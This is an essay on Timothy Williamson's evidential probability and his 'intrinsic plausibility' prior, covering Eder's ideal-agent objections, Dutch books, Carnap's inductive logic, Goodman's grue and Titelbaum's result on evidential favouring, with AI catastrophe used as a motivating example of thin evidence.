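# Intrinsic plausibility as the prior in Williamson's evidential probability, and whether it gives a number for AI catastrophe

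## Evidential probability and the prior it starts from

The evidential probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is on a given body of evidence, whatever anyone believes about it. People rely on this notion whenever they ask how strongly the evidence supports a theory or a diagnosis, usually without giving a number. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, built a theory of it in chapter 10 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In his theory, how probable a hypothesis is for a person depends only on what she knows and on a starting probability distribution, or prior, that he labels P. P measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation", and Williamson offers no formula for calculating its values.

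The choice of prior matters most where evidence is thin. Evidence seems thin on whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, because this has never happened and so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Anyone who wants the probability of AI catastrophe on present evidence therefore has to ask what prior to start from, and whether intrinsic plausibility can supply it.

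### Chance, credence and evidential probability

Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and covers it with her hand. The coin has already landed, so the physical chance that it shows heads is now either 1 or 0. Ben has not seen how it landed, so on his evidence the probability of heads is 1/2. But Ben feels lucky and is 90% confident of heads, so his credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9. The three figures do not conflict, because they measure different things.

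Williamson makes the same distinctions on page 209 of the book with examples from science. A proposed law of nature may be quite improbable on the evidence so far even though its objective chance of being true is 1. There may also be strong evidence against a hypothesis that everyone is irrationally certain of. Chances still affect evidential probability through the evidence. For example, the figure of 1/2 depends on Ben's knowledge that the coin is fair.

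Credence and evidential probability are easy to confuse because people report both in the same words. A researcher who says she puts AI catastrophe at 10% is reporting her credence. She could be wrong about whether catastrophe is 10% probable on her evidence.

Williamson also denies that evidential probability is the credence that a perfectly rational being would have on the same evidence. His argument uses the case of a logical truth that nobody believes. In *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, Eder defends a credence reading against him and describes his view as one on which evidential probabilities are objective and independent of credences of any kind.

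### Probability on everything one knows

The probability of a hypothesis h on evidence e is

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e),

provided that P(e) is greater than 0. In words: take all the probability that P gives to e, and ask what share of it lies where h is true as well. Moving from P(h) to P(h | e) in this way goes by the name of conditionalization.

Williamson illustrates the rule with an example in *E = K, but what about R?*, a later handbook chapter on his theory of evidence. Someone picks a number N at random from 1 to 100, and h is the hypothesis that N is odd. A completely reliable device reports that N is either 50 or an odd number below 50. That leaves 26 candidates, 25 of them odd, so the probability of h is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the device had instead reported that N is either 50 or an odd number above 50, the probability of h would also be 25/26. But the two reports together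 leave only 50, so the probability of h given both is 0, even though each report alone is excellent evidence for h.

Williamson uses the case to argue against thinking of evidence as weights on a pair of scales. The case also shows why e has to be a person's total evidence. Someone who has both reports but conditionalizes on only one of them gets 0.96, when the right answer is 0. The case is easy because "at random" gives every number a prior of 1/100, so the puzzle specifies P, which few questions outside puzzles do.

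Williamson holds that e contains everything the person knows and nothing else, which he abbreviates as E = K. He argues for this from what evidence is used for. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good explanations explain it, and probabilities are conditional on it. To be used in these ways, evidence has to consist of propositions, which are true or false. These propositions should be true, since a false one would rule out some true hypotheses. The person also needs some access to them, and the obvious kind of access is knowledge.

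It follows that a person's evidence is always true, but it can still mislead. In Williamson's example, someone has skilfully framed a woman for a crime. The police know where the fingerprints are and what the witnesses said, and on that evidence it is highly probable that she is guilty, even though she is innocent.

It also follows that people can be wrong about what their evidence is. Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. He thinks he knows that he saw a zebra, so he wrongly counts this as part of his evidence. He may then misjudge how probable other things are on the evidence he really has. Williamson thinks people can still follow the advice to proportion belief to the evidence, just as a cook can follow the rule "add salt when the water boils" although she sometimes makes mistakes about whether the water is boiling (page 223 of the book).

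In Williamson's theory, everything a person knows is part of her evidence and so has probability 1 on that evidence, because P(e | e) = 1. This does not require absolute certainty, because a proposition can later stop being evidence. Williamson imagines seeing one red and one black ball go into an empty bag, so he knows that a black ball went in. He then draws a ball ten thousand times, putting it back each time, and it is always red. The probability of that was 1/2^10,000, tiny but not zero, and after seeing it he would reasonably start to doubt whether the second ball was black. He no longer knows that a black ball went in, so that proposition drops out of his evidence and its probability falls below 1.

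The usual Bayesian model, which treats learning as updating probabilities, cannot reproduce this, because each new piece of evidence updates the result of the last update and whatever reaches probability 1 stays there. Williamson instead goes back to P every time and conditionalizes it on whatever the person knows now. So P comes first in explanation, not in time, and nobody ever has to have been in a state of total ignorance with P as her opinions.

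P also gives the baseline for judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. In another of Williamson's examples, a coin is tossed ten times, and h is the hypothesis that it landed the same way each time, which has an initial probability of 1/512. Witness A says that he saw the first six tosses and all were heads. Witness B then says that she saw the last four and all were tails. A breaks down and admits that he was lying. With only B's word left, h has a probability of about 1/64. That is higher than the initial 1/512 but lower than the roughly 1/16 that h had just before B spoke, when A's story was still believed. The sensible answer is that B's statement supports h, and we get that answer by comparing with P, not with the opinions people had just before she spoke.

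### What the prior does to the answer

The rule has a second form that separates the contribution of the prior from that of the evidence. Write the formula once for h and once for not-h, and divide the one by the other. P(e) cancels, and what remains is

P(h | e) / P(not-h | e) = [P(h) / P(not-h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)].

The left side is the odds on h given the evidence. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if h is true divided by its probability if h is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* starts from the same two components, which it calls likelihoods and prior plausibility assessments.

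Suppose the evidence is ten times likelier if h is true. If h started at 0.01, its prior odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 0.09. If h started at 0.5, its prior odds were even, and they become 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. The same evidence leaves h probably false from the one starting point and probably true from the other. Stronger evidence brings the two answers together, though not quickly:

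| Likelihood ratio | Probability of h from a prior of 0.01 | Probability of h from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

Someone who starts at 0.01 needs evidence a hundred times stronger to reach the probability that someone who starts at 0.5 has in the first row. Whatever evidence they share, the second person's odds are always 99 times the first person's.

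Bayesians have theorems showing that differences between priors "wash out" as evidence accumulates. Williamson objects (p. 212) that the theorems hold only in the limit and establish nothing about anybody's present position. For any finite body of evidence, he adds, a sufficiently eccentric prior will lead to almost any conclusion. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, a retrospective on the book, points out that the theorems also assume that everyone updates on the same evidence. Neither point matters much to someone estimating the bias of a coin that she can toss a million times, but both matter for a hypothesis about an event without precedent.

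The prior also cannot always be separated neatly from the evidence. If h is "this coin has two heads", the probability of seeing heads given h is 1, with no judgement of plausibility needed. But not-h often covers many different possibilities. If h is that AI will cause a catastrophe, not-h covers every way it might not, and the probability of today's evidence given not-h is an average over all of those ways, weighted by how plausible each one is. Those weights also come from P. Two people can therefore disagree about a likelihood ratio, and seem to disagree about the evidence, because they have different priors.

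### What Williamson claims for P

P can matter a lot, so we want to know what it is. Williamson's statement of it is on pages 211 to 213 of the book and mostly concerns structure.

P obeys the axioms of probability. Every proposition gets a non-negative real number, every logical truth gets 1, and if two propositions are inconsistent, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. Williamson treats these axioms as substantive claims, like the axioms of set theory, and not as an indirect definition of the word "probability". For example, restricting P to real numbers limits how many gradations of probability there can be.

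P has a value for every proposition, including those that nobody has ever considered. This would be a strange assumption in a theory of credence, because people have no degree of belief in propositions they have never considered. Williamson replies that P does not represent anyone's credences, actual or hypothetical.

The axioms also give logically equivalent propositions the same probability. A complicated truth of logic therefore has probability 1 on anyone's evidence, even if they have never seen a proof and have every reason to be unsure. Williamson accepts this because he thinks the mathematical simplicity is worth losing some detail about how people come to know mathematics. He also compares evidential probability with incompatibility, which does not distinguish between logically equivalent propositions either. So evidential probability in his sense does not describe a mathematician's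 growing confidence in a conjecture, at least where the conjecture is a truth of logic.

No rule based on the form of sentences defines P. The logician Rudolf Carnap had hoped to build an inductive logic on such rules, a programme Williamson calls "moribund".

Lastly, Williamson says that the notion of intrinsic plausibility "can vary in extension between contexts", so the phrase may pick out different distributions in different settings. The book gives this point half a sentence, and it deserves more. Eder takes Williamson to mean that evidential probabilities do not vary from agent to agent and that the evidence determines them uniquely. Williamson's remark and Eder's reading can both be right if the relevant context is the one in which somebody asks the question, not the situation of the person whose evidence it is. But then two inquiries could start from different prior probabilities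 for the same hypothesis without either being mistaken, and we would have to specify the inquiry when stating the hypothesis's probability on the evidence.

None of this fixes a value of P except for logical truths and logical falsehoods. Williamson calls his own characterization "blatantly vague" and refuses to give an operational definition, which would specify P by a procedure for measuring it, such as watching how people bet. He says that requiring mathematicians to define "set" precisely would abolish set theory, and that sometimes it is best to theorize with a vague but powerful notion and let the theory refine it.

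He supports this mainly by comparing probability with possibility. The concept of possibility is also vague, and no one can define it by the form of sentences. Yet it is indispensable, and some precise truths hold of it. For example, "A or B" is possible if and only if A is possible or B is possible. He suggests that probability is in the same position and that this is not a serious defect.

The comparison with possibility answers the charge that a notion with no definition must be empty, but it is less help to anyone who wants a number. The rule about "A or B" does not settle whether A is possible, and the addition axiom does not settle whether P(A) is 0.01 or 0.5. That is tolerable for possibility, because there are only two answers and people can often see which is right. Probability has a continuum of answers, and the worked example above depended on which of them was correct. This could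 be a reason to allow vague priors, or priors that lack a value for some propositions, but Williamson's official P is a single distribution with no missing values.

Williamson's second defence is against subjective Bayesians, who identify probabilities with credences and require little more than that these be consistent with one another. Their theory looks more exact than his because they can define credence fairly precisely in terms of betting behaviour. Williamson answers that this advantage disappears when they apply the theory. Their successful treatments of particular problems assume that people have "reasonable" priors, and we judge a prior reasonable by whether it fits our intuitions about the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses, so their theory is just as vague in practice, though less obviously. In the retrospective, Williamson similarly argues that scientists choose priors as reasonable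 for the case at hand, given what they already know, and that many priors that satisfy the axioms equally well would give quite unreasonable results.

That seems right about practice. As a defence of P, it shows that the main rival has the same unsolved problem. Eder, who does not set out to refute Williamson's interpretation, observes that he gives no fully fleshed-out account of these probabilities. Williamson would probably agree. On page 213 he writes that his remarks are not meant to smother all doubts about the initial distribution. He postulates it tentatively, to see what use it has in a theory of evidential probability. He says in the retrospective that he first combined E = K with a prior distribution in a 1998 article, and that the book made the combination part of a larger theory of knowledge.

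P therefore has to be justified by its results, which depend on the answers to two questions that the axioms leave open. The first is how anyone could know, before any evidence is in, that a hypothesis is more plausible than its rivals, when no formula or measurement will show it. The second is whether such knowledge, if people have it, is ever exact enough to give a number when the set-up doesn't supply one, unlike in the case of the hundred integers.

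## The logical truth nobody believes, and why the prior is nobody's degree of belief

On pages 209 to 211 of the book, Williamson argues against the natural proposal that P describes an ideal thinker, though he thinks it comes close. On this proposal, the probability of a hypothesis on our evidence is the credence that a perfectly rational being would have in it if she had exactly our evidence, and P is the credences she starts from. If this were right, we could look for P's values by asking what perfect rationality requires, and we would not need a separate notion of intrinsic plausibility.

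Williamson begins with an example. On our evidence, it is very probable that there are no perfectly rational beings, but a perfectly rational being with our evidence would not be very confident of that. Her existence changes the situation she is supposed to judge. Definitions in terms of what would happen if something were so often fail in this way, because making the condition true can change other facts. Someone might reply that a being could be perfectly rational without realizing it, so Williamson gives a more careful version.

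### Moore's paradox and the unread formula

The careful version uses Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, since people often fail to notice rain. But nobody can sensibly believe it, because anyone who believes it believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false.

The puzzle also arises for credences. An example is the sentence "It is raining, and no one has great credence that it is raining", where a great credence is 0.9 or more. A conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts, so anyone with coherent credences who gives the whole sentence 0.95 must give at least 0.95 to rain. Then someone does have great credence that it is raining, and the sentence is false.

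Williamson's argument replaces the rain with a truth of logic. Suppose a computer prints a random formula ten thousand symbols long, and nobody has tried to work out whether it is true. Call it F, and suppose it happens to be a truth of logic. Let N be the hypothesis that no one has great credence in F. On our evidence N is very probable, say 0.95. Since F is true in every possible case, "F and N" is true in exactly the cases where N is true, so its probability is also 0.95. On the ideal-thinker proposal, a perfectly rational being with our evidence would therefore have credence 0.95 in "F and N". But "F and N" has the same form as the sentence about rain, so great credence in it would be irrational. The perfectly rational being's credence in N therefore cannot be the probability of N on our evidence.

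Williamson's candidate for F concerns Goldbach's Conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For all we know, the conjecture follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. If it does, the statement that it follows, suitably formalized, is a truth of logic in which hardly anyone has great credence. Williamson adds that we can never be confident of having found an example, because anyone confident that F is a truth of logic already has great credence in F. The argument requires only that such examples exist. It also assumes that people can believe one truth of logic without believing another, even though P gives every truth of logic the same value.

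Williamson argues that a perfectly rational being would have great credence in F, would be aware of this, and so would have little credence in N. But then she would know something about her own state of mind that is not part of our evidence. A perfectly rational being with exactly our evidence is therefore impossible, so there is no credence that she would have.

### Eder's premises

The argument takes Williamson about a page. Eder spells it out so that we can see what someone would have to deny. She states the proposal as a definition: the probability of a proposition on evidence e is r if and only if, necessarily, the ideal agent has credence r in it if e is her total evidence. She then attributes three premises to Williamson, which in terms of F come to this:

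1. On our evidence, it is highly probable that no one has great credence in F.
2. Necessarily, an ideal agent has the same credence in any two logically equivalent propositions.
3. Necessarily, whatever her total evidence is, an ideal agent does not have high credence in "F, and no one has great credence in F".

If the ideal agent had our total evidence, she would have high credence in N, by the definition and premise 1. By premise 2, she would then have high credence in "F and N", which contradicts premise 3. So the ideal agent cannot have our total evidence.

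Premise 2 has few opponents. One is David Christensen, who thinks an ideal agent could rationally doubt her own logical abilities and so be less than certain of a logical truth. Eder sets this view aside as controversial and focuses on the words "no one", which must mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3.

If "no one" means "no human being", premise 1 is plausible but premise 3 is not. A non-human ideal agent could be certain of F and also confident that no human being is, just as a teacher can think that 91 is not prime and that none of her pupils believes this. If "no one" also covers ideal agents, premise 3 looks right, at least for an agent who knows that she is one of the beings it covers. But premise 1 then needs an argument. An ideal agent is certain of F by definition, so if ideal agents exist, even only as abstract objects, N is false, and on an objective conception of probability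 our evidence cannot make it probable.

Williamson has a good answer to this. Any ideal agent would by definition be certain of F, but it does not follow that any exist. An ideal agent "in the abstract" is a model of a thinker, and a model does not have credences as a person does. So it can be probable on our evidence that no one, human or otherwise, has great credence in F. Anyone who thinks an omniscient God is fairly probable on our evidence should disagree, since God would be certain of F. Eder has some sympathy with the view that there are no ideal agents, even in the abstract, but she thinks a defender of the argument should give reasons for that view.

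Eder's other doubt is harder to answer. Premise 3 requires the ideal agent to know her own mind, which seems to be a different ability from knowing all of logic. A Bayesian could therefore define the ideal agent as perfect at logic and mathematics but without special insight into her own credences. Such an agent could be certain of F, unaware that she is certain, and 95% confident that no one is certain of F. Eder points out that we construct ideal agents and can therefore adjust them to our needs. The drawback is that ideal rationality then covers only logic and mathematics.

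If evidence is knowledge, even this agent may not be able to have our evidence. Part of Ann's evidence is that she is unsure whether F is true. An improved version of Ann, perfect at logic, would not be unsure, so she could not know that she was unsure. Taking away her self-awareness would not help, because part of Ann's evidence would still be false of the improved Ann. Williamson similarly suggests that, since some of what we know is about our own imperfect minds, it may take an imperfect mind to know exactly what we know.

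### The credence one ought to have

Eder's main reply does not use ideal agents. She proposes that the probability of a proposition on someone's total evidence is the credence that person *ought* to have in it. "Ought" here describes how things would be if they were ideal, and it does not imply that the person can have that credence. Christensen's example is that we call a paranoid schizophrenic irrational without implying that he can do better.

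On this reading, Williamson's argument implies that nobody ought to have our total evidence, rather than that a certain being is impossible. Eder thinks a Bayesian can accept this. Our evidence indicates that no one has great credence in F, but ideally people would, and then the evidence would be different.

The definition has a technical problem, though. If someone ought not to have evidence e, then e is not her evidence in any ideal situation, so "if e is her evidence, her credence is r" is trivially true in all of them. It is true for r = 0.2 and also for r = 0.9, so the definition gives the same proposition two probabilities. Eder avoids the contradiction by restricting the definition to evidence that it is not wrong to have, but she admits that this leaves it unclear what to do with other evidence.

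This seems a serious drawback. The definition probably excludes any body of evidence that reflects our logical failings, and that may be all the evidence anyone has ever had. Williamson considers a similar restriction, to evidence that a perfectly rational creature could have, and replies that "we care about probabilities on our evidence".

A Bayesian who does not want to fault our evidence can deny premise 1 instead. Suppose people ought to be certain of F, and ought to have little credence in N if they are certain of F. Then they ought to have little credence in N whatever their evidence is. If probability is the credence one ought to have, N is improbable on any evidence. But this gives the wrong result for the printed formula. Nobody has tried to work out whether F is true, which is excellent evidence that no one is confident of it. This evidence would be just as good if F were not a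 truth of logic. On Eder's second option, the probability of N would depend on a fact about F that nobody has discovered.

Eder's third option gives up defining probability by credence and keeps only the rule that nobody ought to have a credence that differs from the probability on her total evidence. Someone can obey this rule by having no credence at all. So Ann can be 95% confident that no one has great credence in F while having no credence in F itself or in "F and N". That seems sensible, and it is probably the state most people would be in. Eder says that Bayesians do not give up much here, although they no longer have an account of what evidential probability is.

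Williamson could accept this rule, or something close to it, since it leaves evidential probability independent of credence. He could not accept the stricter rule that a person's credences ought to equal the probabilities on her evidence. Someone who followed that rule would have credence 1 in F and 0.95 in "F and N", which is the self-defeating state the argument describes. Williamson says it may be irrational to match one's credences to the probabilities on one's evidence, and that this may simply reflect one's limited rationality.

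So the argument counts against identifying P with an ideal agent's credences, and against requiring people to match P in every case, but P may still bear on which credences are rational. Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, counts Williamson among those who think that probabilities are degrees of support. These are relations between propositions that hold whatever anyone thinks, and they determine which credences are rational without being credences themselves. Climenhaga leaves open how strict the connection is. The most permissive version has several support functions, and a person is rational if she follows any one of them. The strictest has only one, and rational credence is whatever it gives on her evidence. The case of F is a problem for the strictest version unless that version allows exceptions or gaps.

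Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, adopt Williamson's intrinsic plausibility as their starting distribution and explain credence in terms of it. On their view, to have a high credence in rain is to believe that rain is highly probable. They also accept that if an ideally rational thinker with total evidence e has credence n in something, then its probability on e is n. Williamson's argument does not refute this conditional, because no ideally rational thinker has our total evidence. For the same reason, the conditional gives no value for the probability of N on our evidence.

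Credence and evidential probability can also differ for a reason unrelated to Moore's paradox. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses cases in which someone knows that her evidence strongly supports either a proposition or its negation, but not which. It seems that she can have a credence near 0.5 without thinking that the probability is near 0.5. Lennertz defends the view that credences are thoughts about evidential probability against these cases. Williamson's theory allows such cases, because someone who cannot tell what her evidence includes may be unable to tell how probable a proposition is on it.

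### Bets and the content of the prior

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that we measure people's credences by the bets they will accept. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain should pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If she also has credence 0.6 that it will not rain, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Many Bayesians conclude that rational credences must obey the axioms of probability, so that the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1.

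Williamson denies that such arguments constrain P, and the printed formula shows why he has to. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if F is true and no one has great credence in F. Someone whose credences match the probabilities on our evidence would pay up to 95 cents for it. But she is certain of F, so someone does have great credence in F and the ticket cannot pay. Once she notices that she is certain of F, her evidence changes, and so does the probability of N. Even if this shows that a perfectly rational being would not have these credences, Williamson argues that the probabilities on our evidence need not be different, because they need not be a perfectly rational being's credences. He allows that people with incoherent credences may deserve criticism, but thinks this implies nothing specific about probabilities on evidence, just as it implies nothing specific about physical chances.

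If Dutch books are no guide to P, Williamson cannot use them to argue that P obeys the axioms, so he has to postulate the axioms and defend them by the merits of the theory they produce. He also has no betting test for the value of P. We can find out roughly what someone's credence is by varying the price of a ticket, but we cannot measure P that way.

Williamson (2020) thinks betting is not a very good way to measure credences. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, he points out that someone who refuses on religious grounds to bet may still have credences, such as a high credence that people who bet go to hell. He also warns that a long series of strange bets may create a pattern of credences that was not there before, so we would at least want evidence that the order of the bets makes little difference. These are good reasons to doubt that bets measure credences precisely,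 but they do not give us another way to measure P.

People can still bet by evidential probabilities when they know them. In the same paper, Lottie knows that her ticket is one of 10,000 in a fair lottery with a single winner, so she assigns probability 0.9999 to its losing and bets accordingly. Williamson notes that the example works equally well if the probability she knows is the probability on her evidence. But she gets the figure from what she knows about the lottery, not from the bets. Bets are much less help when there is no lottery to supply a figure. If one person puts the prior probability of a hypothesis at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.1, we can learn from their bets that they disagree, but not who is right.

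## Green and grue emeralds, and why no formal rule fixes the prior

If bets cannot show who is right about a prior probability, perhaps logic can. The economist John Maynard Keynes hoped so in the 1920s, and so did Rudolf Carnap after him. Both treated probability as a weaker version of entailment, which we can check without observing anything. Evidence that entails a hypothesis gives it probability 1, evidence that contradicts it gives it probability 0, and other evidence entails it to some degree in between. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability on evidence that carries no information. If logic settled the degree to which any evidence entails a hypothesis, it would therefore settle the prior too, and people could resolve disagreements about priors by calculation.

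Carnap worked on this from 1942 until his death in 1970. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant degrees of confirmation to be part of the rules of a formal language. If the rules single out one measure, they alone determine whether a statement such as "the probability of H on E is 2/3" is true. A small example shows how this works and where it fails.

### Two objects and one property

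Suppose there are only two objects, a and b, and one property, F. There are four complete descriptions, which Carnap called state-descriptions: both objects are F, only a is, only b is, or neither is. Assigning a probability to each determines the probability of everything else the language can express, so choosing a prior means dividing a total probability of 1 among the four.

The obvious division, 1/4 each, makes the probability that b is F, given that a is F, 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2, the same as before anyone looked at a. Even after a thousand objects that are all F, the probability that the next one is F is still 1/2, as if each were the toss of a coin known to be fair. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Michael Huemer, a philosopher who has tried to rescue this approach, lists Keynes among those who endorsed this division. Carnap rejected it because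 nobody who used it could learn from experience.

Carnap instead gave equal probability to each structure, which specifies how many objects are F but not which ones. With two objects, a and b, there are three structures, in which both, exactly one, or neither is F. Each gets 1/3, and "exactly one" splits its third equally between "only a" and "only b". The probability that b is F, given that a is F, is then 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), which is 2/3. After n objects that are all F, the probability that the next is F is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is called the rule of succession. After 98 such objects, the probability is 99%. This looks like sensible learning, and Carnap's method refers only to the form of the descriptions.

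Now define a new property, G\*. It applies to a if a is F, and it applies to b if b is *not* F. Any fact about the two objects that we can state with F we can also state with G\*. For example, "a is F and b is not" becomes "a and b are both G\*". Carnap's recipe applies to the new vocabulary as well as to the old, and these are the results:

| Complete description | 1/4 each | Equal structures, using F | Equal structures, using G\* |
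|---|---|---|---|
| Both are F | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Only a is F | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Only b is F | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Neither is F | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Probability that b is F, given that a is F | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

After finding that a is F, someone who uses F should expect b to be F, while someone who uses G\* should give 2/3 to b's not being F. Another vocabulary has one name, for the pair, and two properties, "its first member is F" and "its members match". With only one name, there are no names to swap, so each of the four descriptions is its own structure and gets 1/4. The recipe again gives 1/2 to b's being F.

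A recipe that permits learning from a to b has to favour one vocabulary. If it treated F and G\* alike, it would have to give "both are F" and "both are G\*" the same probability, because they have the same form. "Both are G\*" means that only a is F, so "both are F" and "only a is F" would be equally probable. The probability that b is F, given that a is F, would then be 1/2, and the recipe would permit no learning from a to b.

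### Emeralds

G\* is a small version of a predicate invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

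Both hypotheses imply that the emeralds examined so far would look exactly as they did, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds on "all green" against "all grue" are the same as before anyone had seen an emerald. If "all green" was a thousand times as plausible to begin with, it is a thousand times as probable now, and a million more green emeralds this year would not change that. The same is true of any two theories that fit the evidence equally well, including rival models of what an AI system has learned. Waiting until 2030 would decide between green and this version of grue, but there are other versions for 2031 and every later date.

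The definition of "grue" contains a date and the word "or", which makes many people think at first that it is a cheat. Goodman answered that "green" has the same kind of definition for someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. That person could then define "green" as applying to things that are grue if examined before 2030 and bleen if not.

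Banning predicates with awkward definitions would also exclude good ones, as Michael Titelbaum points out in *Not Enough There There* (2010). "Bilaterally symmetrical" is logically complex if we define it by which fins a fish has on which side, but biologists are happy to use it. "At home" referred to three different places during Titelbaum's years as a graduate student, yet it was quite safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day.

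The axioms of probability limit the probabilities of grue hypotheses but do not fix them. Suppose people find new emeralds every day. Then the versions of "all emeralds are grue" for different dates are incompatible, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Infinitely many must be very improbable, but the axioms do not determine which, and they permit a prior on which "all emeralds are green" is very improbable too.

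Williamson judges Carnap's programme moribund and then devotes one sentence to the green/grue problem (p. 211): "The difference between green and grue is not a formal one." His P must therefore favour "all green" over "all grue" for some reason other than the form of the two sentences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia reasonably calls the criticism of Carnap "a bit misleading". Carnap defined a single measure by the form of sentences only in an appendix to his main book on the subject, *Logical Foundations of Probability*, and he later withdrew his support for that measure. Elsewhere he laid down conditions that many measures satisfy, such as regularity, which requires every complete description to have a probability above zero, and symmetry, which requires probabilities to stay the same if we swap the names of objects. He usually stated these conditions in terms of what sentences mean, and he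 intended his predicates to stand for observable qualities. He could therefore reply that "grue" does not stand for the right kind of quality. But that reply gives up the idea that logic alone fixes the prior, because we must first decide that F stands for green and not for grue.

### What mathematicians did with Carnap's conditions

"Moribund" also needs a qualification, because Carnap's conditions became the basis of pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematical logic. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská published a book of that name in 2015. Researchers in the field imagine a rational agent who knows only that her world has objects and properties, represented by uninterpreted symbols. To decide which prior she should adopt, they propose principles and prove which priors satisfy them.

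The principles are mostly about symmetry. It should make no difference if we swap the names of two objects, or swap two properties, or replace a property everywhere with its negation. Another principle, which bears the name of the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, concerns prediction: the probability that the next object is of a given kind should depend only on how many objects we have seen and how many of them were of that kind. In a language with at least two properties, Johnson's principle and the swapping of names together leave a single family of priors, known as Carnap's continuum. The members of the family differ in one number, λ. With one property, if m of n observed objects were F, the probability that the next is F is

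(m + λ/2) / (n + λ).

We can think of λ as a number of imaginary observations, half of them F, that the agent starts out with. The larger λ is, the more real observations it takes to shift her probabilities. In the world of two objects, when a turns out to be F, the probability that b is F is 1 if λ = 0, 2/3 if λ = 2 and about 0.55 if λ = 10. It approaches 1/2 as λ grows. So this family contains Carnap's equal structures, the division into quarters and everything in between, and Johnson's principle allows all of them.

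Adding more principles does not straightforwardly help, because some of the attractive ones are incompatible and no prior satisfies them all. This gives some reason to doubt that logic has one right answer.

The symmetries don't remove the problem with G\* either. Suppose we require that swapping the names a and b makes no difference. In the vocabulary of F, this makes "only a is F" and "only b is F" equally probable, but in the vocabulary of G\*, it makes "both are F" and "neither is F" equally probable. These are different demands on the prior, and someone who sees only uninterpreted symbols cannot tell which one she has made. This is no criticism of the mathematics, because Carnap distinguished pure from applied inductive logic, and the question about emeralds belongs to the applied part.

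### Titelbaum's general result

The example with F and G\* does not show that every theory has this problem, but Titelbaum proved that even theories that do not use probabilities cannot avoid it. His result is about a relation he calls evidential favouring, which holds when a body of evidence supports one hypothesis over another regardless of who has the evidence.

Titelbaum makes only three assumptions about evidential favouring. First, if the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, it does not also favour the second over the first. Second, favouring is substantive, meaning that evidence sometimes favours a hypothesis without entailing it or refuting its rival. For example, our evidence favours the hypothesis that the sun will come over the horizon tomorrow over the hypothesis that a giant Cadillac will, although it is logically consistent with both. Third, favouring depends only on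 form. If we can express the hypotheses and evidence in a sufficiently rich language where swapping some predicates turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged, the evidence should favour neither over the other.

Titelbaum showed that no substantive relation meets this last condition. Given any evidence and any two hypotheses with no special logical connections among them, he constructs a language in which such a swap exists. Under a relation that meets the condition, the evidence therefore cannot favour either hypothesis, except in cases that deductive logic already covers. The languages are all finite, so the result does not depend on the oddities of infinite sets, as some paradoxes about assigning equal probabilities do.

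The result also applies to informal reasoning. A scientist who relies on judgement, or on inference to the best explanation, still favours some hypotheses over others on the same evidence. Unless she favours only what logic requires, she must treat some properties differently from others before the evidence comes in. In Titelbaum's picture, evidence rules out some possible worlds and leaves the rest as they were. Conditionalization works the same way, so any ranking among the remaining worlds was already in P.

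Williamson can accept this much, because he never thought that evidence could favour one hypothesis over another without P. Titelbaum then asks how anyone could find out which properties deserve the special treatment. He imagines Pedro, who believes that there is a list of properties suited to prediction and wants to discover it from his evidence. Pedro's evidence does not entail that green is on the list and grue is not, so he has to ask which list the evidence favours. But he cannot tell what the evidence favours until he has the list. It doesn't help if he starts with a rough list and rough opinions about evidence and adjusts each to fit the other. Either the result depends on where he started, or the adjustment process already treats green and grue differently.

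Titelbaum sees three ways out:

- People can know without evidence which properties are special. He thinks this credits human reason with implausible powers. For instance, "odourless" must once have seemed a very natural property, but the chemicals that humans can smell turned out to have almost nothing in common.
- The evidence does favour some hypotheses, but beyond what logic requires nobody can tell which. Titelbaum calls this hard externalism. His objection is that the followers of Copernicus could tell that their evidence favoured a sun-centred system, even though their list of basic astronomical properties was badly wrong.
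- Favouring is relative to something about the person, such as her language or her prior. This is subjectivism, the view he prefers. Two people with the same evidence could then rationally disagree about the emeralds.

In her doctoral thesis, *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) defends a version of subjectivism on which no coherent opinion about the unobserved is more justified than any other, and she accepts that this amounts to scepticism about induction. On that view, someone who expects blue emeralds in 2030 is making no mistake, provided that her opinions are coherent. Titelbaum does not go this far, since he still thinks there are standards for good reasoning from a person's own standpoint.

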